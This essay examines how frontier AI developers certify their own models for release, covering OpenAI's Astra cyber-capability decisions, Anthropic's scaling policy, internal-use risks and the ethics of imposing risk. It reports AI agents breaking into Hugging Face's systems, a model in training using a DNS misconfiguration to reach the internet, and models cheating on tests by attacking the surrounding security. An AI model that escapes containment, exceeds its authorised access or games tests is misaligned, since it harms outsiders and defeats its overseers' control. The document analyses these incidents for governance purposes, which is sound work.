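# Responsibility and expertise in releasing new technologies without outside approval

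## How a technology is released when no permission is needed

Most new products reach the public because the people who made them decided they were ready. In most countries a company can sell a new ladder, phone app or kitchen appliance without asking a public authority for permission. General law still applies, and a court may make the company pay if somebody gets hurt, but the company decides whether the product is safe enough to sell. Legislators have made exceptions for a fairly short list of technologies. A drug company may not market a new medicine, and an airline may not fly passengers in a new type of airliner, until a government agency has approved it.

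Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is not on that list. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies write the rules for judging whether their models are safe, run most of the tests and choose the launch date. The harm can fall on people who never agreed to the risk. For example, criminals may use a model to break into the computers of a hospital that has never bought an AI product. Other industries have given different answers to the old questions of who should make such a decision, what they need to know to make it well, and how much difference an outsider with a veto would make.

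A release decision is a decision to make a technology available, or to use it, where it can affect people other than its developers. A car maker that drives a prototype on public roads has made a release decision, even though nobody can buy the car yet, because the car can affect pedestrians.

### Four tasks inside one decision

Every release decision involves four tasks, which different people can do. Someone sets the safety standard, which is the rule for what counts as safe enough. Someone gathers evidence, usually by testing. Someone judges whether the evidence shows that the product meets the standard, and someone decides whether to release it. The last two tasks are distinct, though they tend to be treated as one. A company can conclude that its product meets the standard and still hold it back, or conclude that it fails and release it anyway.

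When the developer does all four tasks, it certifies itself against its own standard. Self-certification means that the developer declares its product safe enough and can release it without anyone's permission. A developer can also self-certify against a standard that somebody else wrote. In the United States, the federal government takes over one of the four tasks by writing the safety standards for cars, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. The manufacturer runs the tests, certifies that the car complies and starts selling it. The regulator can test cars afterwards and force a recall, but it does not approve the model beforehand.

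An outside check is an audit, test or review by outsiders who can report what they find but cannot forbid the release. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations that do such checks access to models and systems inside its labs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Under a permission regime, the law forbids release until an outside body approves it. New medicines are the usual example. The drug company designs, runs and pays for most of the clinical trials. The regulator sets the standard, judges the company's evidence, and can refuse approval.

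| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Gathers the evidence | Judges the evidence | Decides on release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification, own standard | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Frontier AI models |
| Self-certification, legal standard | Government | Developer | Developer | Developer | Cars in the US |
| Outside check | Developer or government | Developer and outsiders | Developer, with outsiders reporting their own view | Developer | Evaluators inside OpenAI |
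| Permission regime | Government | Mostly the developer | Government agency | Agency can refuse; developer launches only after approval | New medicines |

Real cases can fit more than one row. OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy a Californian law on frontier AI and a European code of practice, so its self-certification already has some legal structure around it. But the protocols in that document are OpenAI's own, and the company still uses its own older framework to define how it handles the most serious risks. The tasks also overlap. Whoever picks the tests helps set the standard, because a danger that nobody tests for cannot hold up a release. This overlap is small for car brakes, where engineers settled the tests long ago, but large for AI models.

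### The standard that an AI company writes for itself

An AI company sets its standard in a safety framework, its own published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to deploy the model.

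Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser in form. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, lists four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research, especially research on AI itself. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit itself to the industry recommendations, reasoning that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would determine the pace of development.

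Until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. The current version commits it to delay only in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

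Some thresholds are less exact than they look. Anthropic will treat the automated-research threshold as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. It will also treat it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend looks set to bring still greater acceleration. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the normal rate. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power as the year before and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

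The arithmetic is fairly clear, but deciding what the normal rate would have been without AI help is much harder, and here Anthropic has had to interpret its own rule. In July 2026 it revised the text so that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stays level only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch the onset of runaway acceleration, and that a level trend is no sign of that. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic both made it and decided to accept it.

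Version 3.4 was the ninth edition in under three years and the fifth of 2026. Frequent revision is not suspicious in itself, since the technology changes quickly and a fixed rule would soon test for the wrong things. But Anthropic can also relax a rule after failing to meet it. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that a review of the first year found one round of tests had been finished three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months because, the company said, the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well be true, and the three-day delay did no harm. Still, Anthropic could make this change itself, whereas a drug company that misses a regulator's deadline cannot double the time allowed.

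Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to that policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to elect some of its directors and which has no financial stake in the company.

### From test results to a decision

The process starts with capability tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the preceding few days and expert assessments. It then expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*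 (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI's staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying machine when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

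OpenAI then compared the results with its framework. A model meets the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra qualified. The published results cover one browser engine and a small number of hardened systems, while the threshold requires "many", so someone had to judge whether the evidence was enough. In this case, OpenAI resolved the doubt against its own commercial interest.

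Other capabilities are even harder to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of a list of tests to pass.

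Such an argument can run to many pages. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has thought of the threats that matter. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Readers can see where they disagree with an argument like this, which they can't do with a test score alone. But a persuasive author can also sway the judge more with an argument than with a score, and at this stage both work for the same company.

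Anthropic's goals for improving its safeguards follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. The company publishes them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute, points out that they are not hard commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system to do this, compared the results with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. The system may be well engineered, but Anthropic set the goal, chose and ran the comparison, and judged the result itself.

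Then the company reviews the evidence internally. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next, including deployment. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and if such a report concerns the officer, it must go to at least one board member.

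Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, on a schedule not tied to launches. With each new model it also publishes a system card, which is a technical description of the model. If the company considers the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, there is also a separate risk analysis. The officer's approval is part of the process in either case.

Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards that a model needs. These staff have the closest view of the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership, which is responsible for revenue and launch dates, can approve or reject their recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

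At Anthropic, the board and the Trust mostly learn of a decision after the executives have made it, when the chief executive and the officer share the risk report they have approved. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that the model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. That argument is the most tempting one in a race, and the approval requirement is probably the strongest internal check in the policy. It only works if the executives admit they are relying on the argument. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a report, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

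OpenAI set up its committee in May 2024, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). In September of that year, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a launch until the company had resolved the committee's safety concerns, and that it had already reviewed the safety assessment of a model called o1. On paper, then, OpenAI's directors can stop a release. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His new role is to check OpenAI's work from the inside, but he asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

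### Restricted, shelved, postponed

In 2026, some developers held back products under standards they had set themselves, although a company that sets its own standard might be expected to pass every product. Any fair account of self-certification has to address these cases.

OpenAI released Astra in September, with restrictions, after finding that the model met OpenAI's highest danger level and then that the safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. The demonstrated attacks support the first finding. For the second, the published evidence consists of comparisons with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security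 systems. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

Those are large improvements, but they do not settle how much is enough. In the trick-request tests, the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the filters and monitoring around it have to catch the rest. The framework also gives no figure at which risk becomes "sufficiently" small. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

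Four weeks later OpenAI made the opposite decision about the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to a list of the year's incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. At the start of the month it had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, citing in particular how reliably it stayed within its authorised scope. The first model's good result evidently did not carry over to its successor, and OpenAI's internal process caught this before the public launch.

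Anthropic made its decision earlier in a model's development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the start moved from November to January and that Anthropic shifted more than 100 further employees to safety projects. This was not strictly a release decision, because the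 model did not yet exist, but it pushes back every release decision that would have followed.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gap, the delay put Anthropic at some disadvantage, and the shelved launch did the same to OpenAI. Self-certification can therefore hold back a release even when the developer loses by it. The three cases don't show how often the same process approves a model that it should have stopped, because developers can announce only the problems they notice.

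In each case, the company could also have chosen otherwise without asking anyone, and it can still change its mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. In 2026, holding a model back was still largely voluntary. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a judgment Anthropic would make itself, based on its own evidence.

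### Use inside the company

Since 2026 at the latest, frontier AI models have been able to harm the public before launch. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed similar breaches. None of the AI systems involved was working for a customer at the time, but the breaches still harmed outsiders. Under the definition given earlier, deciding to run such a model with a possible route to the internet is therefore a release decision.

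In August 2026, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which linked the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra to the growing risks of more capable systems and called for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. *Path to Astra* distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a model that takes unauthorised actions on its own, and OpenAI notes that unauthorised actions are a danger during internal development as well as after launch. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It also delayed certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, until the end of August.

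OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes each stage in more detail. During research, models run in sealed environments without live internet access. Once staff begin to use a model in their daily work, they can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. This raises the risk, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. It has also built a control system that can stop a research model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order.

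A model can gain access to the outside world during research, before anyone has decided to release it. On 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company had decided to train the model in isolation but had misjudged how well it was isolated, so the evidence needed before a training run has to cover the containment as well as the model.

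The companies have begun to treat these earlier moments as decisions that need their own justification. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company halted GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic's August report describes a review before a model enters internal use. Lotz reported that Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei's proposals for legislation would go further by requiring developers to assess the risks before training or internal deployment begins.

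For now, a company carries out the four tasks itself when it uses a model internally, just as it does for a launch, but outsiders can see less of internal use. After a public launch, customers try the model, researchers probe it and journalists write about what goes wrong. When a company uses a new model on its own code, outsiders usually learn of it only from the company. Under its current policy, Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed before.

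## Risk to others and the question of what is safe enough

Companies decide many things alone, such as what to charge and whom to hire, and few people think they need an outsider's approval for that. The argument for treating release differently has three steps:

1. Releasing a technology can expose people to risks that they have not accepted.
2. Whoever exposes other people to a risk needs a justification that holds for those people.
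3. The developer's own belief that the risk is worth taking is not such a justification.

If all three are true, a developer needs more than its own confidence before it releases a product. The argument leaves open what else it needs, which might be published evidence, money set aside for victims, or a regulator's approval. Someone could accept every step and still think that allowing innovation without permission serves the public better than requiring permission.

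### Raising a stranger's chance of harm

People who sign up for a chatbot accept some risk by choosing to use it. But if a new model makes a cyberattack more likely on a hospital that has never bought an AI product, releasing the model exposes the hospital and its patients to a chance of harm they have not agreed to. This is called risk imposition.

It is debatable whether a risk of harm does anything to a person if the harm never happens. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes an engineer who must decide whether to strengthen a bridge before one very heavy load crosses it. If she doesn't, there is a 50% chance that it will collapse. She leaves it alone, and it holds. If only the outcome mattered, her decision would have been right, but almost nobody would accept that. By the same reasoning, a product launch that harms nobody may still have been reckless.

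An AI company that releases a model without checking what criminals could do with it can share the blame if they use it to attack the hospital, even though the company means no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts dropping a brick on someone with dropping a brick from a high building without first checking that nobody is below. The careless act is morally different but still blameworthy, and releasing a model without checking how criminals could use it is much like it.

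It is harder to say what counts as exposing someone to a risk. Hansson leaves open whether a person must make the harm more probable or must help to cause it. Suppose a rival's model already gives hackers the same help. Releasing another model barely changes the hospital's chance of being attacked, although the hackers may well use the new model in the attack. The developer has imposed almost no risk if imposing a risk means making harm more probable, but a serious one if it means helping to cause the harm. Anthropic requires its board and Trust to approve any risk report that relies on the argument that rivals' models already pose the same risk. That requirement looks sensible, since philosophers have not settled the question.

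### The driving objection

Professional risk analysts mostly consider a risk acceptable if the total benefits to everyone outweigh the total risks. A polluting factory in Sweden can pass this test because it enriches the country, even though the people living nearby breathe the pollution and get only a small part of the money. Hansson thinks this treats people as containers for gains and losses. He starts from a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it.

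Hansson's example of a gas leak shows how respecting such a right can lead to more deaths. One repairman can stop the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he does not. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. But refusing leads to about nine more deaths on average, and the neighbours have rights too.

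The strongest objection to a right against risk is that it would forbid ordinary activities such as driving. Every car in your town slightly raises your chance of a violent death, without your consent. If you could veto other people's driving for that reason, your neighbours could veto your driving and your coal fire, and eventually nobody could do anything. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examined two ways to avoid this result and found serious practical problems with both.

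The simplest solution is a threshold, so that the right covers only risks above a certain size. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in the 1970s that people who believe in strict rights have no principled reason to ignore a small probability of harm, since they think stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Scale is another problem, and it matters a good deal for software. A one-in-a-million chance of death sounds negligible to each person who faces it, but if 300 million people face it, about 300 will die.

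The other option is to allow the risk and make whoever imposed it compensate the people it harms. Endörfer defends a version of this within contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Banning a highly beneficial activity outright would sacrifice large benefits and is hard to defend, so compensation for its victims is likely to be a large part of any fair compromise. Compensation works fairly well for car crashes, which an insurer can pay for, but much less well for harms that kill the victims or cost more than everything the developer owns. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* turns this limit into a principle: it is wrong to risk a harm greater than anyone could realistically repair.

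Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, points out that people who impose risks also have rights. A ban on all risk would wrong people who need to drive to work, so any workable principle has to account for the rights of both sides.

Hansson's own answer is that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He reaches this rule by revising simpler ones. If other people could expose you to a risk only when you gained more from it than you stood to lose, strangers could not drive in your town, since their trips do nothing for you. He therefore allows an exchange, in which they may drive near you because you may drive near them. But most real exchanges involve different risks. You may live beside a factory whose product you never buy, while somebody far away puts up with the fumes from making something you use. Hansson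 therefore asks whether the whole system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. He adds the requirement of fairness because a society could pass that test even if a lower class did all the dangerous work and ended up only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

I think this is the best of the replies, although Hansson calls it preliminary and does not say how to measure a fair share. It also applies to systems rather than to single acts such as a release. An AI company could argue that each of its launches is acceptable because AI as a whole will benefit everyone, an argument that would permit almost any launch.

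Driving also differs from frontier AI in ways that weaken the objection. Drivers impose roughly similar risks on one another, whereas a handful of AI companies impose risks on billions of people who impose nothing comparable in return. The public, not individual drivers, also sets speed limits and decides who may hold a licence. The driving example shows that individuals cannot each have a veto, but it doesn't support letting whoever creates a risk decide how much of it is acceptable.

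Hansson's final rule requires reasons for exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith, to a risk, and not just evidence that the risk is acceptable in general. A developer who tells her only that it looked into the risk and is confident has given her very little reason to accept it. Hansson adds that for a layperson, the chance that the experts are wrong can be the largest part of the risk. Suppose engineers put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the chance of disaster is 10%. Ms. Smith then faces a risk of about one in 10,000, a hundred times the engineers' figure, and it is rational for her to worry.

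A developer may know its product better than anyone, and its opinion should count as an expert's. But if it publishes evidence that others can check, that evidence justifies the release and the developer's confidence adds little. It is harder to decide how much evidence is enough.

### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when you accept or reject a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with mechanics who cannot tell whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect. If they judge wrongly, they will either ground a sound aircraft, which is a false alarm, or let a dangerous one fly. Nearly everyone would prefer the false alarm. In research, however, scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing a real effect, because they don't want to fill the textbooks with effects that aren't there.

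Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. In *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000), Douglas developed the point with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. She argued that when a scientific error would have consequences outside science, scientists need values other than the love of truth to decide how much error to tolerate. According to MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site, she kept finding dioxin researchers who justified their choices by a concern that over-regulation could hurt the economy or that under-regulation could hurt public health.

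In a more alarming example from Hansson, you open a revolver, check it carefully and say that you know it is empty. Someone then points it at your head and asks whether he may pull the trigger. You say no, which isn't irrational even though you have the same evidence as before, because a mistake would now kill you.

A company that declares a product "safe enough" is making a claim about the product and judging how bad it would be if that claim were wrong. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI slowed down on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A company that waited for proof of danger could have carried on after seeing the same test results. OpenAI's choice was more cautious, but it was still a choice about values, which could not be settled by engineering knowledge.

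If technical staff reported only probabilities and left the value judgments to whoever makes the decision, others could see part of those judgments, but values would still affect the technical work. Hansson argues that people cannot keep track of every doubt as a probability and have to treat many things as settled in order to work. Values also affect the choice of method, the background assumptions and the interpretation of the data. Before anyone writes down a probability, a test team has already decided how many runs to do, what sort of attacker to imitate and when to stop looking.

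Tests can also miss serious dangers. Hansson estimates that studies of disease in human populations can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is at least about a tenth of the normal level. The lifetime risk of a common deadly disease such as lung cancer is around 10%, so a chemical could kill one in a hundred people exposed to it without the studies detecting it. Yet the thresholds usually proposed for concern about a risk of death are one in 100,000 or one in a million. AI tests have a similar weakness. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of passing a hundred test runs without misbehaving. Whether a hundred clean runs are enough depends on how much harm the model could do when it misbehaves.

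### Where society and the developer draw the line

A little algebra shows how the cost of an error affects the standard. Suppose that a release brings society a benefit B if all goes well and a harm H if it goes badly, that the probability of its going badly is p, and that holding the product back brings neither. The expected value of release, meaning the average result weighted by probability, is

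(1 − p)B − pH.

Release is worthwhile for society when this is above zero. Rearranging gives B > p(B + H), or

p < B/(B + H).

If the harm would equal the benefit, society should release the technology when the probability of harm, p, is below 50%. The threshold falls to 1% if the harm would be 99 times the benefit, and to 0.01% if it would be 9,999 times. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and on p but disagree about release because they differ on how bad the harm would be.

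Now take a developer who receives half of the benefit, with the rest going to customers and others, and who bears only 5% of the harm. The developer comes out ahead when

p < 0.5B/(0.5B + 0.05H).

With B = 1 and H = 99, society's threshold is 1/100, or 1%, and the developer's is 0.5/5.45, or about 9.2%. Suppose the developer honestly estimates the risk at 5%. On average, it gains about 0.23 by releasing, while society as a whole loses 4. The developer therefore releases a product that society should have stopped, even without lying, cutting corners or misreading a test.

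These further cases, again with B = 1 and H = 99, show that the gap depends on the ratio between the developer's two shares.

| Developer's share of the benefit | Developer's share of the harm | Highest risk at which it gains by releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 34% |
| 50% | None | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% |

A developer whose share of the harm equals its share of the benefit has the same threshold as society, however small those shares are. Liability may therefore help, because it makes developers pay for more of the harm. In the last row, the developer captures so little of the benefit that it holds back products society would want. The formula shows that a developer's threshold will be too high or too low whenever its two shares differ, so it doesn't support caution in general.

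The model also fits the cases from 2026 in which AI companies held back their own work. A developer with a threshold of 9.2% will still stop a release if it estimates the risk at 15%, so self-certification should catch the worst cases. It fails when the risk falls between the two thresholds, because the developer sees the danger clearly but still gains by going ahead.

The model has only one good outcome and one bad one, while a real release can do good and harm at once. Its only options are to release now or never, although a developer can also wait, run more tests or restrict access, as OpenAI did with Astra. It assumes that no rival would release the same thing anyway. It measures lives and revenue in the same units and treats p as known, although biases may lead a developer to underestimate it. It also assumes that developers care only about their own gains and losses, when many worry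 about their reputation and some worry about everybody else.

Two of the formula's omissions matter more than the others. It adds up gains and losses across people, which Hansson objects to, so a release could pass the test even if all the harm fell on patients who got none of the benefit. It also relies on averages, which are a better guide for some decisions than for others. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, the region can count on saving about 100 people a year, because luck evens out over many accidents. Luck can't even out over a single, irreversible disaster. Many people would accept a slightly worse average to avoid such a disaster, and I don't think that is irrational.

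### Release as an experiment on the public

For a new technology, p may be little better than a guess. van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little practical experience with it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass, a computer worn as a pair of spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, from a university textbook, treats the distinction as a matter of degree, so even a new bridge may be slightly experimental.

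Car airbags are an example of this sort of experiment, because the public took part in the last stage of testing, though nobody described it to them that way. Before manufacturers fitted airbags on a large scale, around 1990, engineers ran laboratory crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones that represented infants and pregnant women, and changed the designs based on the results. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. Engineers then studied the real accidents and made such injuries much rarer and less severe.

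Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* described engineering as a form of social experimentation. Doctors need informed consent from the people they experiment on, and Martin and Schinzinger thought engineers should get it from the people their products might affect. But an engineer often cannot find all of these people, and requiring consent from each would let any one of them veto a technology, which would rule out even driving. Sometimes nobody knows the risks yet, so people cannot be informed of them. Martin and Schinzinger proposed that developers publish what a rational person would need to know, and that a group representing people with similar interests consent for them. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may again be too strict, and that it is doubtful whether a majority's agreement is still informed consent.

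He started with three sets of rules for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule. He sorted their articles under the four standard principles of medical ethics, then adapted them into 16 conditions for responsible experiments with technologies whose risks may be unknown and may fall on whole communities.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change course or stop; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises |
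| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect for autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it |

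OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 does fairly well on avoiding harm. The tests before launch and the restricted access to its most advanced cyber functions fit the conditions on learning first and scaling up deliberately. OpenAI can tighten the filters or cut off a user, and it showed that it was willing to stop when it halted the successor model. But withdrawing a model does not remove attack programs that people have already made with it. Monitoring is also in tension with privacy, since a company has to look at its customers' requests to catch misuse.

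It is reasonable to expect benefits from Astra, especially for defenders who could use it to find and fix flaws. Responsibilities inside the company are fairly clear on paper, but it is less clear who would be responsible for what if a criminal used the model against a hospital.

The release does worst on autonomy. OpenAI published its test results, but few hospital patients will have read them. No democratically legitimate body had to approve the launch. Customers can complain or cancel their subscriptions, but a hospital could withdraw from this experiment only by taking its computers off the internet. As for justice, a small hospital with old software is among the most vulnerable subjects. Wider access for defenders may help it eventually, but if thieves publish its patients' records, nobody can make those records private again.

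OpenAI could meet most of the conditions on avoiding harm by itself, and largely did. The conditions on approval, influence and withdrawal give some power to people outside the company. Van de Poel calls his list a first attempt, and a company could fairly argue that no product would launch if it had to satisfy the whole list in full. Even so, a developer that meets only the conditions within its own control is experimenting, however carefully, on people who had no say in the experiment.

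Careful experimenting also works only if the mistakes are small enough to learn from. Each airbag failure hurt only a few people, so engineers could study it and improve the design. Van de Poel's conditions on containment and gradual scaling are meant to keep mistakes small, but this is difficult with software because one flaw can affect millions of computers at once.

*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) turned the 16 conditions into working procedures for AI in schools and universities. Researchers would first consult the people involved, then run small tests in controlled settings, and only then try the product in ordinary classrooms. The procedure would be advisory while the teacher stays in control and compulsory once the teacher hands some of the oversight to the AI. If early tests suggested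 that students were becoming dependent on the product, the university's ethics committee might have to pass the decision to a public committee. A researcher would thus need a committee's approval to try an AI tutor on a few classes, though the company that built the tutor's underlying model needed no one's approval to release it.

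## Technical expertise and social expertise

Anyone who decides on a release needs both technical and social expertise, and few people have both. Technical expertise is knowledge of how a product works and how it behaves under given conditions. Social expertise is knowledge of how people and institutions will use, misuse, depend on and respond to a product. A security engineer can find out whether an AI model writes working attack programs, but she may have no idea how long a small hospital takes to install a fix, or whether anyone there has that job.

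| Question about a new AI model | What it takes to answer | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Can it write a working attack on hospital software? | Technical expertise | Security testers |
| Which criminals would use it, and for what? | Social expertise | Police, people who negotiate with extortionists |
| How fast do small hospitals install fixes? | Social expertise | Staff who run hospital computers |
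| How many extra attacks would be too many, given the benefits? | A judgment about values | Nobody, by virtue of expertise |

The last row matters because technical and social experts both tend to slip from predicting harms to deciding whether they are acceptable. A specialist in hospital management can say that a week without computers would delay hundreds of operations, but she has no more right than a patient to decide that the delay is justified.

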